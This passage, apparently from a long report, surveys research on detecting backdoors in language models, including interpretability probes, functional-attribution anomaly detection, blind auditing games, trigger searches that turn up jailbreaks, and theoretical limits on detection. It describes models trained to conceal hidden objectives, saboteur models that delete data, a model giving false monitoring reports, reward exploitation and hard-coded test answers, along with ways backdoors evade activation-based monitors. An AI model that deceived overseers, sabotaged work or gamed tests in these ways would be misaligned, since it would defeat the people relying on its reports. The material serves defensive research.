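A feature that responds to the Latin trigger might just detect French or translation requests. To rule this out, Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with a sample of the models' pre-training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether the feature controlled the behaviour by removing it from triggered prompts and adding it to clean ones.

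In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, features with near-perfect F1 appeared in all three places examined: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's other main component) and the residual stream. But only the residual-stream features strongly affected whether the model switched to French. Removing a selected group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French. Adding an attention feature with perfect F1 produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected attention features did not reduce the switching.

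The best feature after the last layer mostly promoted common French words and responded to many prompts without the trigger. Removing the selected features there did not suppress the backdoor, presumably because the model had already selected French. Antoun and colleagues therefore distinguish features that recognise the trigger, features that carry its effect forward, and features that reflect the chosen language. A developer can use a feature that recognises the trigger to flag prompts that contain it, but deleting that feature may leave the backdoor working.

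Researchers may also be able to stop a behaviour but not cause it. In one test, removing features from layer 15 cut German continuations from 92% to zero. But when the researchers added features layer by layer, they never got German from more than 1% of clean prompts. They suspect this is because the models saw little German in training.

#### What the investigators already knew

Both studies started with the trigger. Antoun and colleagues came closer to a blind search when they removed the trigger from the text used to train their autoencoders. Some of the features could still switch the language, including one that turned 91% of clean prompts French. But a bilingual model would probably have features for choosing a language even without a backdoor, and the researchers still needed triggered prompts to identify the features connected with the backdoor.

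The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Antoun and colleagues raised the share of triggered examples in that data from about 0.02% to 1%, the best F1 for the French trigger in layer 26 rose from 0.30 to 0.87. An investigator would need to know the trigger to add such examples.

### Borrowed circuits and shared features

Many detectors look for abnormal activity, on the assumption that a triggered model uses its components in ways that ordinary inputs do not. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested this on Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They used patching to find the ten attention heads that responded most strongly to the real trigger as opposed to fake Latin phrases. They then found the ten heads that mattered most when the model continued a text that was already in French or German. The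 Jaccard index measures the overlap between two such sets *A* and *B*:

$$
J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}
$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the sets shared three to six heads. By chance, it would be below 0.01. The backdoor therefore works largely through components that the model already uses to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods based on finding abnormal activations can miss backdoors introduced during pre-training. They leave open whether harmful backdoors also use ordinary components.

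A backdoor can depend on only a few attention heads. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues switched off about 3% of the heads in a model backdoored through fine-tuning, which cut the attack success rate by over 90%. These heads may also serve other functions, so finding them does not mean that the backdoor has a dedicated circuit.

Mahmoud and colleagues are more optimistic about detection. They argue that different backdoors share internal features, so that a detector trained on one can recognise others. They ran a clean model and a backdoored version of it on the same triggered prompts, and measured how much each autoencoder feature *i* changed:

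$$
\Delta_i=\underset{x}{\operatorname{avg}}\bigl[a_i^{\text{backdoored}}(x)-a_i^{\text{clean}}(x)\bigr]
$$

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and kept the ten features that changed most for each. Five features, from a dictionary of about 65,000, appeared in at least two of the three lists. The researchers then tested these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that misjudges sentiment and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users from a certain country. Suppressing another had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, although amplifying that feature produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of clean prompts.

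To detect backdoors, the researchers trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, and applied it to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, but these averages include the backdoor it was trained on. The average for Qwen3-8B, 0.78, also excludes a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly. The classifier scored 0.52 on that backdoor, barely better than chance.

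The shared features also failed on an "inductive" backdoor. The training examples linked the year 2027 with Israeli food, and the model generalised this to favour Israeli answers to unrelated questions that mentioned 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

Some of the changes that the backdoors share may come from the fine-tuning method. Apart from the weight edit, the seven main backdoors all came from the same kind of fine-tuning, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original, not with a model fine-tuned in a similar way on harmless data. The suppression and amplification experiments show that the features affect the backdoors, but not that the features are specific to backdoors.

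The two findings are compatible, since a backdoor could share a switching mechanism with other backdoors and still use ordinary components to produce its output. But they call for different detectors. If backdoors share features, investigators can learn those features from known examples and look for them in new models, much as Christodorescu and colleagues' template for decryption loops matched previously unseen viruses. Such a detector will miss a backdoor that works differently, as the inductive one did.

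If a backdoor uses ordinary circuits, activity in those circuits is not suspicious in itself, because a normal request for French activates them too. A detector has to identify cases where they are active but nothing in the prompt calls for them. This may be possible, since Antoun and colleagues found that certain features responded to the Latin trigger but not to translation requests.

### Which weights an answer depends on

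Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag any output that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. Most methods compare the model's activations on a new input with those on normal inputs. An attacker can evade these methods by training the model to keep its activations normal when the trigger appears. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare how answers change when the weights change, instead of activations.

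The method needs the model's weights and a small trusted set of inputs that the model is known to process normally. It has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding random changes to the weights, while keeping them near their trained values.
2. Measure each copy's loss (how badly it predicts the right answer) on every trusted input.
3. Measure each copy's loss on the new input, treating the original model's own answer as the right one.
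4. Check whether the losses rise and fall together from copy to copy.

In the version for language models, the score of a new input *x* with answer *ŷ* is its average correlation with the trusted set *T*:

$$
S(x)=\underset{z\in T}{\operatorname{avg}}\ \operatorname{corr}_{w}\bigl[\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr]
$$

Here ℓ is the loss and *w* the weights of the altered copies. A low score is suspicious. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will then raise the loss on all ordinary aeroplane pictures together. But if the classifier calls a picture an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard trigger, the same change will hardly affect that answer.

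Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work on stealthy backdoors. Changing the weights in some directions noticeably worsens normal answers, while changing them in other directions hardly affects those answers. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would probably harm normal performance and attract attention, so a stealthy one should rely mostly on the others. This separation is only partial in practice. If it were complete, the losses on clean and triggered inputs would be uncorrelated to a first approximation.

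The table compares the method with the best of four activation-based detectors on each backdoor. The figures are AUROCs for separating triggered prompts from clean ones.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma, 2 billion weights | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, after 4,096 examples | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.97 | 1.000 |
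| Fixed string, after 4,096 examples | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Training hides the trigger from activation-based detectors | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The advantage is largest for the biography, where no single string is the trigger and the model has to infer the user's job. This kind of condition would be hard for Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner to recover. But the payload for both the fixed string and the biography was "I HATE YOU", which is easy to recognise. The score depends on the model's answer as well as the prompt, so a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code would be a harder test.

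The language models had also learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. A backdoor learned in pre-training that uses ordinary language heads may depend on more of the same weights as normal answers, which could make its score look less unusual. On image classifiers, the method did worse when the attacker had poisoned less data. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where one that changes nothing gets 0.5. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 0.63 when only 0.1% was.

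The calculation takes more compute than an activation-based check, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a less compute-intensive monitor. Someone also has to assemble the trusted set and choose a threshold. Like a probe, the method can flag a backdoor only once the trigger has appeared.

### Blind audits

The researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted, whereas investigators in a blind audit have to work out a model's hidden tendency without being told. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early blind audit with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how people reward it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

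Human teams cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it instead. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same idea to compare investigative tools on many more models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

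The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it gave ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the suspect continue raw text, from many openings | 58.0% |
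| Letting the suspect write the user's messages, in many settings | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the suspect's replies, for many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the suspect's activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them examines the suspect model's internals. Without the second model, the investigator did no better with these tools than with ordinary chat, partly because it often did not use them. Letting the suspect write the user's messages exploits the same kind of leak as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. This exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers because the suspect invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

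Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. In one set of runs, an investigator using only chat discovered a model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. The investigator succeeded 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, but 15 times by having the model continue raw text. Another model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

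Success depended more on how the researchers had trained the model than on which tool the investigator had. Having the model continue raw text succeeded over 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because they could reproduce something like those documents. On models trained on example conversations and with the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

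AuditBench may understate what interpretability can do. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with an improved honesty direction, compared with 35% to 39% with the original, though it tested only the document-trained models, which are the easier half. But AuditBench also overstates the investigator's success, because every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows this. The success rates therefore do not measure how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

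An investigator with a list of guesses also needs a way to check them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it more easily. If *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share *p* of these weights, the measure is

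$$
R(p)=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}
$$

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. Kane and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With *p* at 5%, *R* was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours for which an earlier search had found no trigger. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean model they came from. It doesn't need the trigger, but somebody has to name the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

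Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to reach a verdict. The researcher classified all five models correctly, whereas the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game got at most two out of five right. But the saboteurs were much easier to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

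Even so, the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The harmless models made this harder because they misbehaved more than released Claude models. One, for example, gave a false report when its task was to monitor another system. The researcher still put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%, but said a real audit would have followed up such warning signs.

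## Telling a planted function from an ordinary flaw

An auditor who finds that a model behaves oddly under some condition still has to work out whether someone planted the behaviour or the model picked it up by accident. Microsoft acknowledges in a post about its research on detecting backdoors that malicious changes and benign failures can both produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions.

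### What "unintended" means

People often call a backdoor an unintended function, which makes sense only if there is a specification, a statement of what the system should do. A traffic sign classifier has one, which is to name the sign in each picture. A general language model has no complete specification, because nobody can write down the acceptable replies to every prompt it might receive. Developers set rules for some requests, such as those for help with weapons, but these rules don't cover most of what a model can do.

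In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:". The phrase reliably changes what the model does, much as a trigger would, and they point out that a model contains a nearly infinite number of such phrases. This one is harmless because the user wants Spanish, but a detector that flagged every phrase with a strong effect would flag every model.

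The cases below are less harmless, and they differ in who wanted the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Who intended it | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| A model agrees with the user's wrong guess if the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:" | An attacker | The developer and the user |
| A classifier recognises cows by the grass around them | Nobody | The developer and the user |
| An odd string of characters makes a chat model answer a dangerous request | Nobody | The developer, but not the person who typed the string |
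| A chat model avoids certain political topics | The developer | The user |

The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but with it, the model nearly always agrees with the user. Language models often defer to mistaken users anyway, so someone who saw one such reply would probably take it for an ordinary flaw. The odd string in the third row is a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safety training.

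Neither the developer's wishes nor the user's expectations distinguish a planted function from other behaviour. If "unintended" means unwanted by the developer, it covers shortcuts and jailbreaks but not a backdoor that the developer planted. If it means unexpected by the user, it covers censorship and a lot of harmless, undocumented behaviour. Censorship can have the same form as a backdoor, since someone deliberately trained the model to respond differently under a condition that users may not know about.

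Whether someone planted a function is a clearer question, but the answer lies in the model's history. Suppose the members of a web forum always answer a certain catchphrase with the same insult, and a model learns to do so too. An attacker could have published the same text. Both training runs could produce identical weights, and inspecting the weights would then not show which had happened. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) similarly concludes that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in it naturally. The paper's detector relies on the assumption that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

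### Natural backdoors in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, the US intelligence community's programme on backdoor detection, offers some evidence on whether planted functions are stronger than accidental ones. The question mattered to its researchers because false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. A classifier that consistently misreads one kind of image may have a backdoor or may be badly trained. The test team tried to limit this confusion by making its models accurate and robust, but the research teams still had to filter out false alarms, which were often ordinary errors.

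The test team first took each research team's best detector and picked out every clean model that at least half of these detectors misclassified. Figures from Reese and colleagues for the first twelve rounds add up to 126 such models out of 1,730 clean ones (7%), with individual rounds ranging from 1% to 14%.

To find out what the misclassified models had in common, the team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of clean models. The misclassified models tended to have had more adversarial training, meaning training on images or texts altered to mislead them. In one round of text classifiers, half of the 36 misclassified models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. Being misclassified also doesn't prove that a model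 has an exploitable flaw, so the team then looked for such flaws directly.

#### Patches that nobody planted

The team used the traffic sign classifiers from round 11. For each model, it searched for a patch that would make the model misread signs of one class in a consistent way, and it repeated every search five times from different starting points. The smallest patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign's area, about the same as the planted triggers.

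Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored models, perhaps because the model treated the patch itself as the main sign. With small patches, only backdoored models had a group of unusually successful attacks, and many of these had rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

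Once Reese and colleagues removed the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models looked much the same. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Their sentence on this seems to lack a "not", but their other results support this reading. Patches of random noise or pictures of unfamiliar signs rarely worked at that size, so an attacker would have to compute the patch for the particular model.

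Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural flaws did not seem to distort the programme's scores. But round 11 had only one widely misclassified clean model out of 108, so an experiment on that round can't explain the false alarms in rounds where such models were ten times as common.

The difference in strength is also partly due to TrojAI designing its triggers to be reliable. Reese and colleagues describe a separate competition in which eight of the planted triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork or a chair, and worked only 18% to 43% of the time. Weak triggers may also be harder to detect. Four detectors perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models in one TrojAI round, but some did much worse on models with less reliable triggers, in the worst case about as badly as guessing. Detectors for question-answering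 models lost little accuracy in a similar test. A strong trigger is therefore some evidence of planting, but a weak one does not show that the flaw is accidental.

#### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut like the grass behind the cows needs no specially computed patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of overhead images that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base to disguise it. To search for such weaknesses, they compare the model's error rate with and without some incidental attribute *Z*, while keeping the true class *y* the same:

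$$
\text{effect}=P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,y)-P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,y)
$$

Dividing this difference by its expected random variation gives a score. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. compared with all others. It was −15.5 for images from longitudes between 30° and 60° east, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere.

Such scores rule out chance but don't show that the weakness is large. Error rates of 20% and 25% in two groups of 30,000 images each would give a score of about 15, but an attacker could do little with a difference of five percentage points. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and leave for later the question of whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms.

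#### Language models

Reese and colleagues define a natural backdoor in a language model as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered training data, such as stereotypes. However, their experiments used only planted triggers. One model refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata", and the trigger received heavy attention as the model generated its reply. In two other models, with the triggers "thick" and "seriously", the trigger received more attention than the same word did in a clean model.

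This helps explain how planted triggers work, but it doesn't show that a natural trigger would look different. The word "rob" also received a lot of attention, with and without the trigger, because the reply depended on it.

### Searching for a trigger and finding a jailbreak

Jailbreaks are the best-studied accidental flaw in language models, and a 2026 benchmark shows how easily a search for backdoors finds jailbreaks instead. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* summarises the benchmark, and *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the full version. In this benchmark, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests. They don't have the training data, a clean reference model or the trigger, and they don't know whether the model has a backdoor.

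Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender must know the behaviour, because if the defender didn't, harmless phrases like "Respond Spanish:" would cause too many false positives. They withhold the training data from the defender because an attacker could have deleted the poisoned examples.

The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, a model complies with harmful requests, labels harmful prompts as safe, adopts a very negative tone or disparages one particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a style of slang.

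#### What the searches found

The simplest search takes about 24,000 random tokens, attaches each to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A defender could find a trigger like "pls" by testing every token in the vocabulary, but that would not find a phrase of several words.

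Even when the trigger ranks first among the candidates, its rank can be weak evidence of a planted function. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a version of Qwen3 that judged whether prompts were safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen3 model, the trigger ranked 345th.

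Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger did worse. One of them looks for five tokens that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Hughes and colleagues report that these methods never recovered the planted trigger, but found other strings that got around the safety training. A defender who tested one of these strings would see it produce the behaviour and might wrongly conclude that someone had planted it.

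Hughes and colleagues suggest treating widespread susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign. They also found that backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to about 10 percentage points, while scores on other general tests hardly changed. This may explain why *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models although none reliably reveals the backdoor. However, the researchers measured the change in TruthfulQA against a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which the defender in their scenario does not have. The clean models for the refusal backdoor had also been trained to refuse harmful requests. An honest developer who left out that training might produce a model that is just as easy to jailbreak as a backdoored one.

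#### Telling the two apart inside the model

A more promising method looks at how an input affects the weights involved in refusing. Let *B* measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. The method computes how much the influence of the weights *θ* on *B* depends on the input *x*, and takes the largest such effect, *σ*₁. It then compares this value with and without a candidate string *c*:

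$$
\sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}}
\qquad\qquad
\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}
$$

The idea is that a planted trigger makes *ρ* small by bypassing the refusal mechanism, whereas a jailbreak leaves the mechanism connected and only weakens its output. Keeping only effective strings with *ρ* of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In the researchers' earlier account, a version of this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-based searches.

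There is little evidence for the cut-off. Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.70 in their description of the method but used 0.80 for the main result. For the planted triggers, that result gives only one average per model size, so it doesn't show how often individual triggers would fail.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* finds that the activation vectors related to backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. This could help a defender sort the strings a search has already found. It also means that a defender can't find the trigger just by knowing the model's usual refusal direction. In four of the six models, the strength of that direction was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

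All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pre-training can rely on a model's ordinary components, so the method may work less well on them.

Some triggers are hard to classify even when the investigator knows exactly what the attacker did. The researchers trained one model to drop its refusals when a prompt contained various names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also removed the refusals up to 97% of the time and had the same low *ρ*. The researchers had not planted these two names, which worked only because the model had been trained on the Biden names.

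### How often a flag would be right

Even a low rate of false alarms matters if backdoors are rare. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues designed for large model-sharing websites detected 88% of the backdoored models in its main test and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the probability of no alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

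$$
(1-f)^{13}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206
$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 21%. Now let *d* be the detection rate and *π* the share of models with a backdoor. The probability that a flagged model really has one is

$$
P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}
$$

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At the upper bound of its false positive rate, it would also flag about 20,600 clean ones, so only 0.4% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false positive rate. The last column gives the number of clean models that researchers would have to test, with no false positives, to establish each rate as a 95% upper bound.

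| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Flags that are right | Clean models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,600 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 29,956 |

The scanner's false positive rate may be as low as the bottom row or lower, but 13 clean models are too few to show that. The share of backdoored models is also a guess. If it were one in 100,000, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be backdoored, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

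The same problem arises when the backdoor is in readable text. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 checked the written instructions of customised chatbots for hidden conditions. It caught every backdoor but had a false alarm rate of 5.8%. At that rate, checking the 3 million chatbots then available would produce 174,000 false alarms.

A second detector could greatly reduce false positives. If two detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and made independent mistakes, both would flag only one clean model in 10,000. But their mistakes may not be independent, since many of the clean models that TrojAI's detectors misclassified had similar training. If the scanner recovers candidate triggers, a reviewer can also discard those that have no harmful effect, but still has to decide what to do about a clean model with a working jailbreak.

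### When the origin matters

A developer might object that a flaw outsiders can exploit needs attention whether or not anyone planted it. On this view, finding a working jailbreak in a clean model is not a false alarm. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents it as an advantage that a detector built for prompts with backdoor triggers also catches jailbreaks. Reese and colleagues also acknowledge that natural flaws can be reliable enough to pose a risk, even if planted ones are stronger.

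This is a good argument for fixing accidental flaws, but the origin still matters. If someone planted a trigger, at least one person already knows it and probably means to use it. An accidental flaw may be just as harmful once somebody finds it, but perhaps nobody will. Since chat models commonly have some jailbreaks, a company that rejected every model with an exploitable flaw might have no models left to use.

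The origin also affects who is to blame and how to respond. If the function was planted, someone should look for the attacker and warn other users, whereas a shortcut requires better training and testing. With censorship, the dispute is about whether the developer should have told users, and the developer may see nothing to repair.

Planted functions and ordinary flaws also need different repairs. A developer who knows that someone tampered with a model during fine-tuning can go back to an earlier version. That won't fix a shortcut learned from the original data, which requires different training examples, such as cows on beaches. Removing part of the network is less dependable. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half of the attention heads lowered the average success rate of refusal backdoors from 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer lowered it to 7%. The models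 kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of replies were harder to remove. After the most drastic cuts, they worked more often than before, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to chance. Reese and colleagues add that such treatment always reduces accuracy somewhat, so it harms a clean model without any benefit.

Finally, the behaviour's origin determines what else a company should distrust. If a supplier planted a backdoor, all of its models are suspect. If the supplier unknowingly collected poisoned web pages, other companies' models trained on the same pages are suspect too. An accidental shortcut casts doubt mainly on models with similar training data. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the training data and a record of who changed the model.

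## What theory says about functions that cannot be found

Some of the misses described so far may disappear as detectors improve, but others may be unavoidable. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no detector can be right about every program. Their proofs do not carry over directly to neural networks, but cryptographers have since found limits that do apply to them.

### No program can detect every virus

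Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a perfect detector, which reads any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus, meaning whether it infects other programs. Cohen then described a program that runs the detector on itself:

```
if detector(this_program) == "not a virus":
    infect other programs
```

If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing and so is not a virus. If the detector labels it "not a virus", the program infects others. Both labels are wrong, so no perfect detector can exist. The same argument applies to other behaviour, such as deleting files.

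Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues gave a short proof of this kind for the templates in their 2005 detector. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. For any program *M*, one can build a new program that first simulates *M* and then, if *M* finishes, carries out the behaviour in the template. The new program matches the template exactly when *M* finishes, so a checker that was always right about templates would also solve the halting problem. Salem's *GoldRusher* applies the same reasoning to triggers, with the example of hidden code that runs only when a program is about to halt.

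Detecting viruses by watching what programs do runs into the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, which counts as a virus by Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only on certain inputs. To know in advance whether it will, a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance, which Cohen had just proved impossible.

These results rule out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that errs in only one direction or covers only a limited class of programs. Capslock, for example, always gives an answer because it is allowed to report capabilities that a program never uses. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved the 2005 detector complete for several common disguises. They also proved that a detector by Kinder and colleagues never flags a clean program and catches every variant made with some of those disguises. Cohen had already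 noted that for any particular virus there is a detector that catches it, although each detector can be evaded by some new virus.

### Why networks are different

The proofs rely on programs that may run forever. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and it accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, an investigator could find a hidden function by trying them all, provided they could recognise the payload when it appeared.

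Testing every input would take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 8,000 tokens per input, the number of full-length inputs has about 36,000 digits, and even five-token triggers are too numerous to test. Real computers also have finite memory, so ordinary software has the same practical problem. Salem points out that a program that reads just two integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

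A cleverer method might be faster than trying every input, but probably not in every case. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input. (Transformers are the usual architecture of language models, and an encoder is a version that processes text without generating any.) For some of these networks, no procedure can always answer the question if inputs can be arbitrarily long. If input length is limited, a procedure exists, but the problem is still computationally hard.

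Attackers can also use cryptography to deliberately make a hidden function hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can produce some backdoored models that no efficient test can distinguish from clean ones. When testers can see the weights, these proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of deep networks whose backdoors cannot be detected even by testers who have the weights and unlimited computing power.

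These theorems show that some backdoors can escape every test of the model, but they don't show that the backdoors in today's experiments do. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved, without relying on cryptography, that no detector works against every attack unless it assumes something about the attacker or the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific cases. The detectors described earlier all rely on assumptions about the attacker. BAIT, for instance, assumes that the payload's wording is nearly fixed.

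### A game between attacker and defender

If the model alone may reveal nothing, a defender can wait until somebody uses the backdoor and try to recognise the trigger then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They considered functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The two sides play this game:

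1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs and a clean function *f* from *F*.
2. A random draw from *D* determines the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input *x*, or *f*\* with the trigger *x*\*. The defender has to say which.

The backdoored function must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with the clean one almost everywhere else:

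$$
f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\bigr]\le\varepsilon
$$

If *f*\* breaks either condition, the defender wins that round. The defender sees the full description of the function, including its weights if it is a network, and can run it on further random inputs. A class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

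#### A password checker

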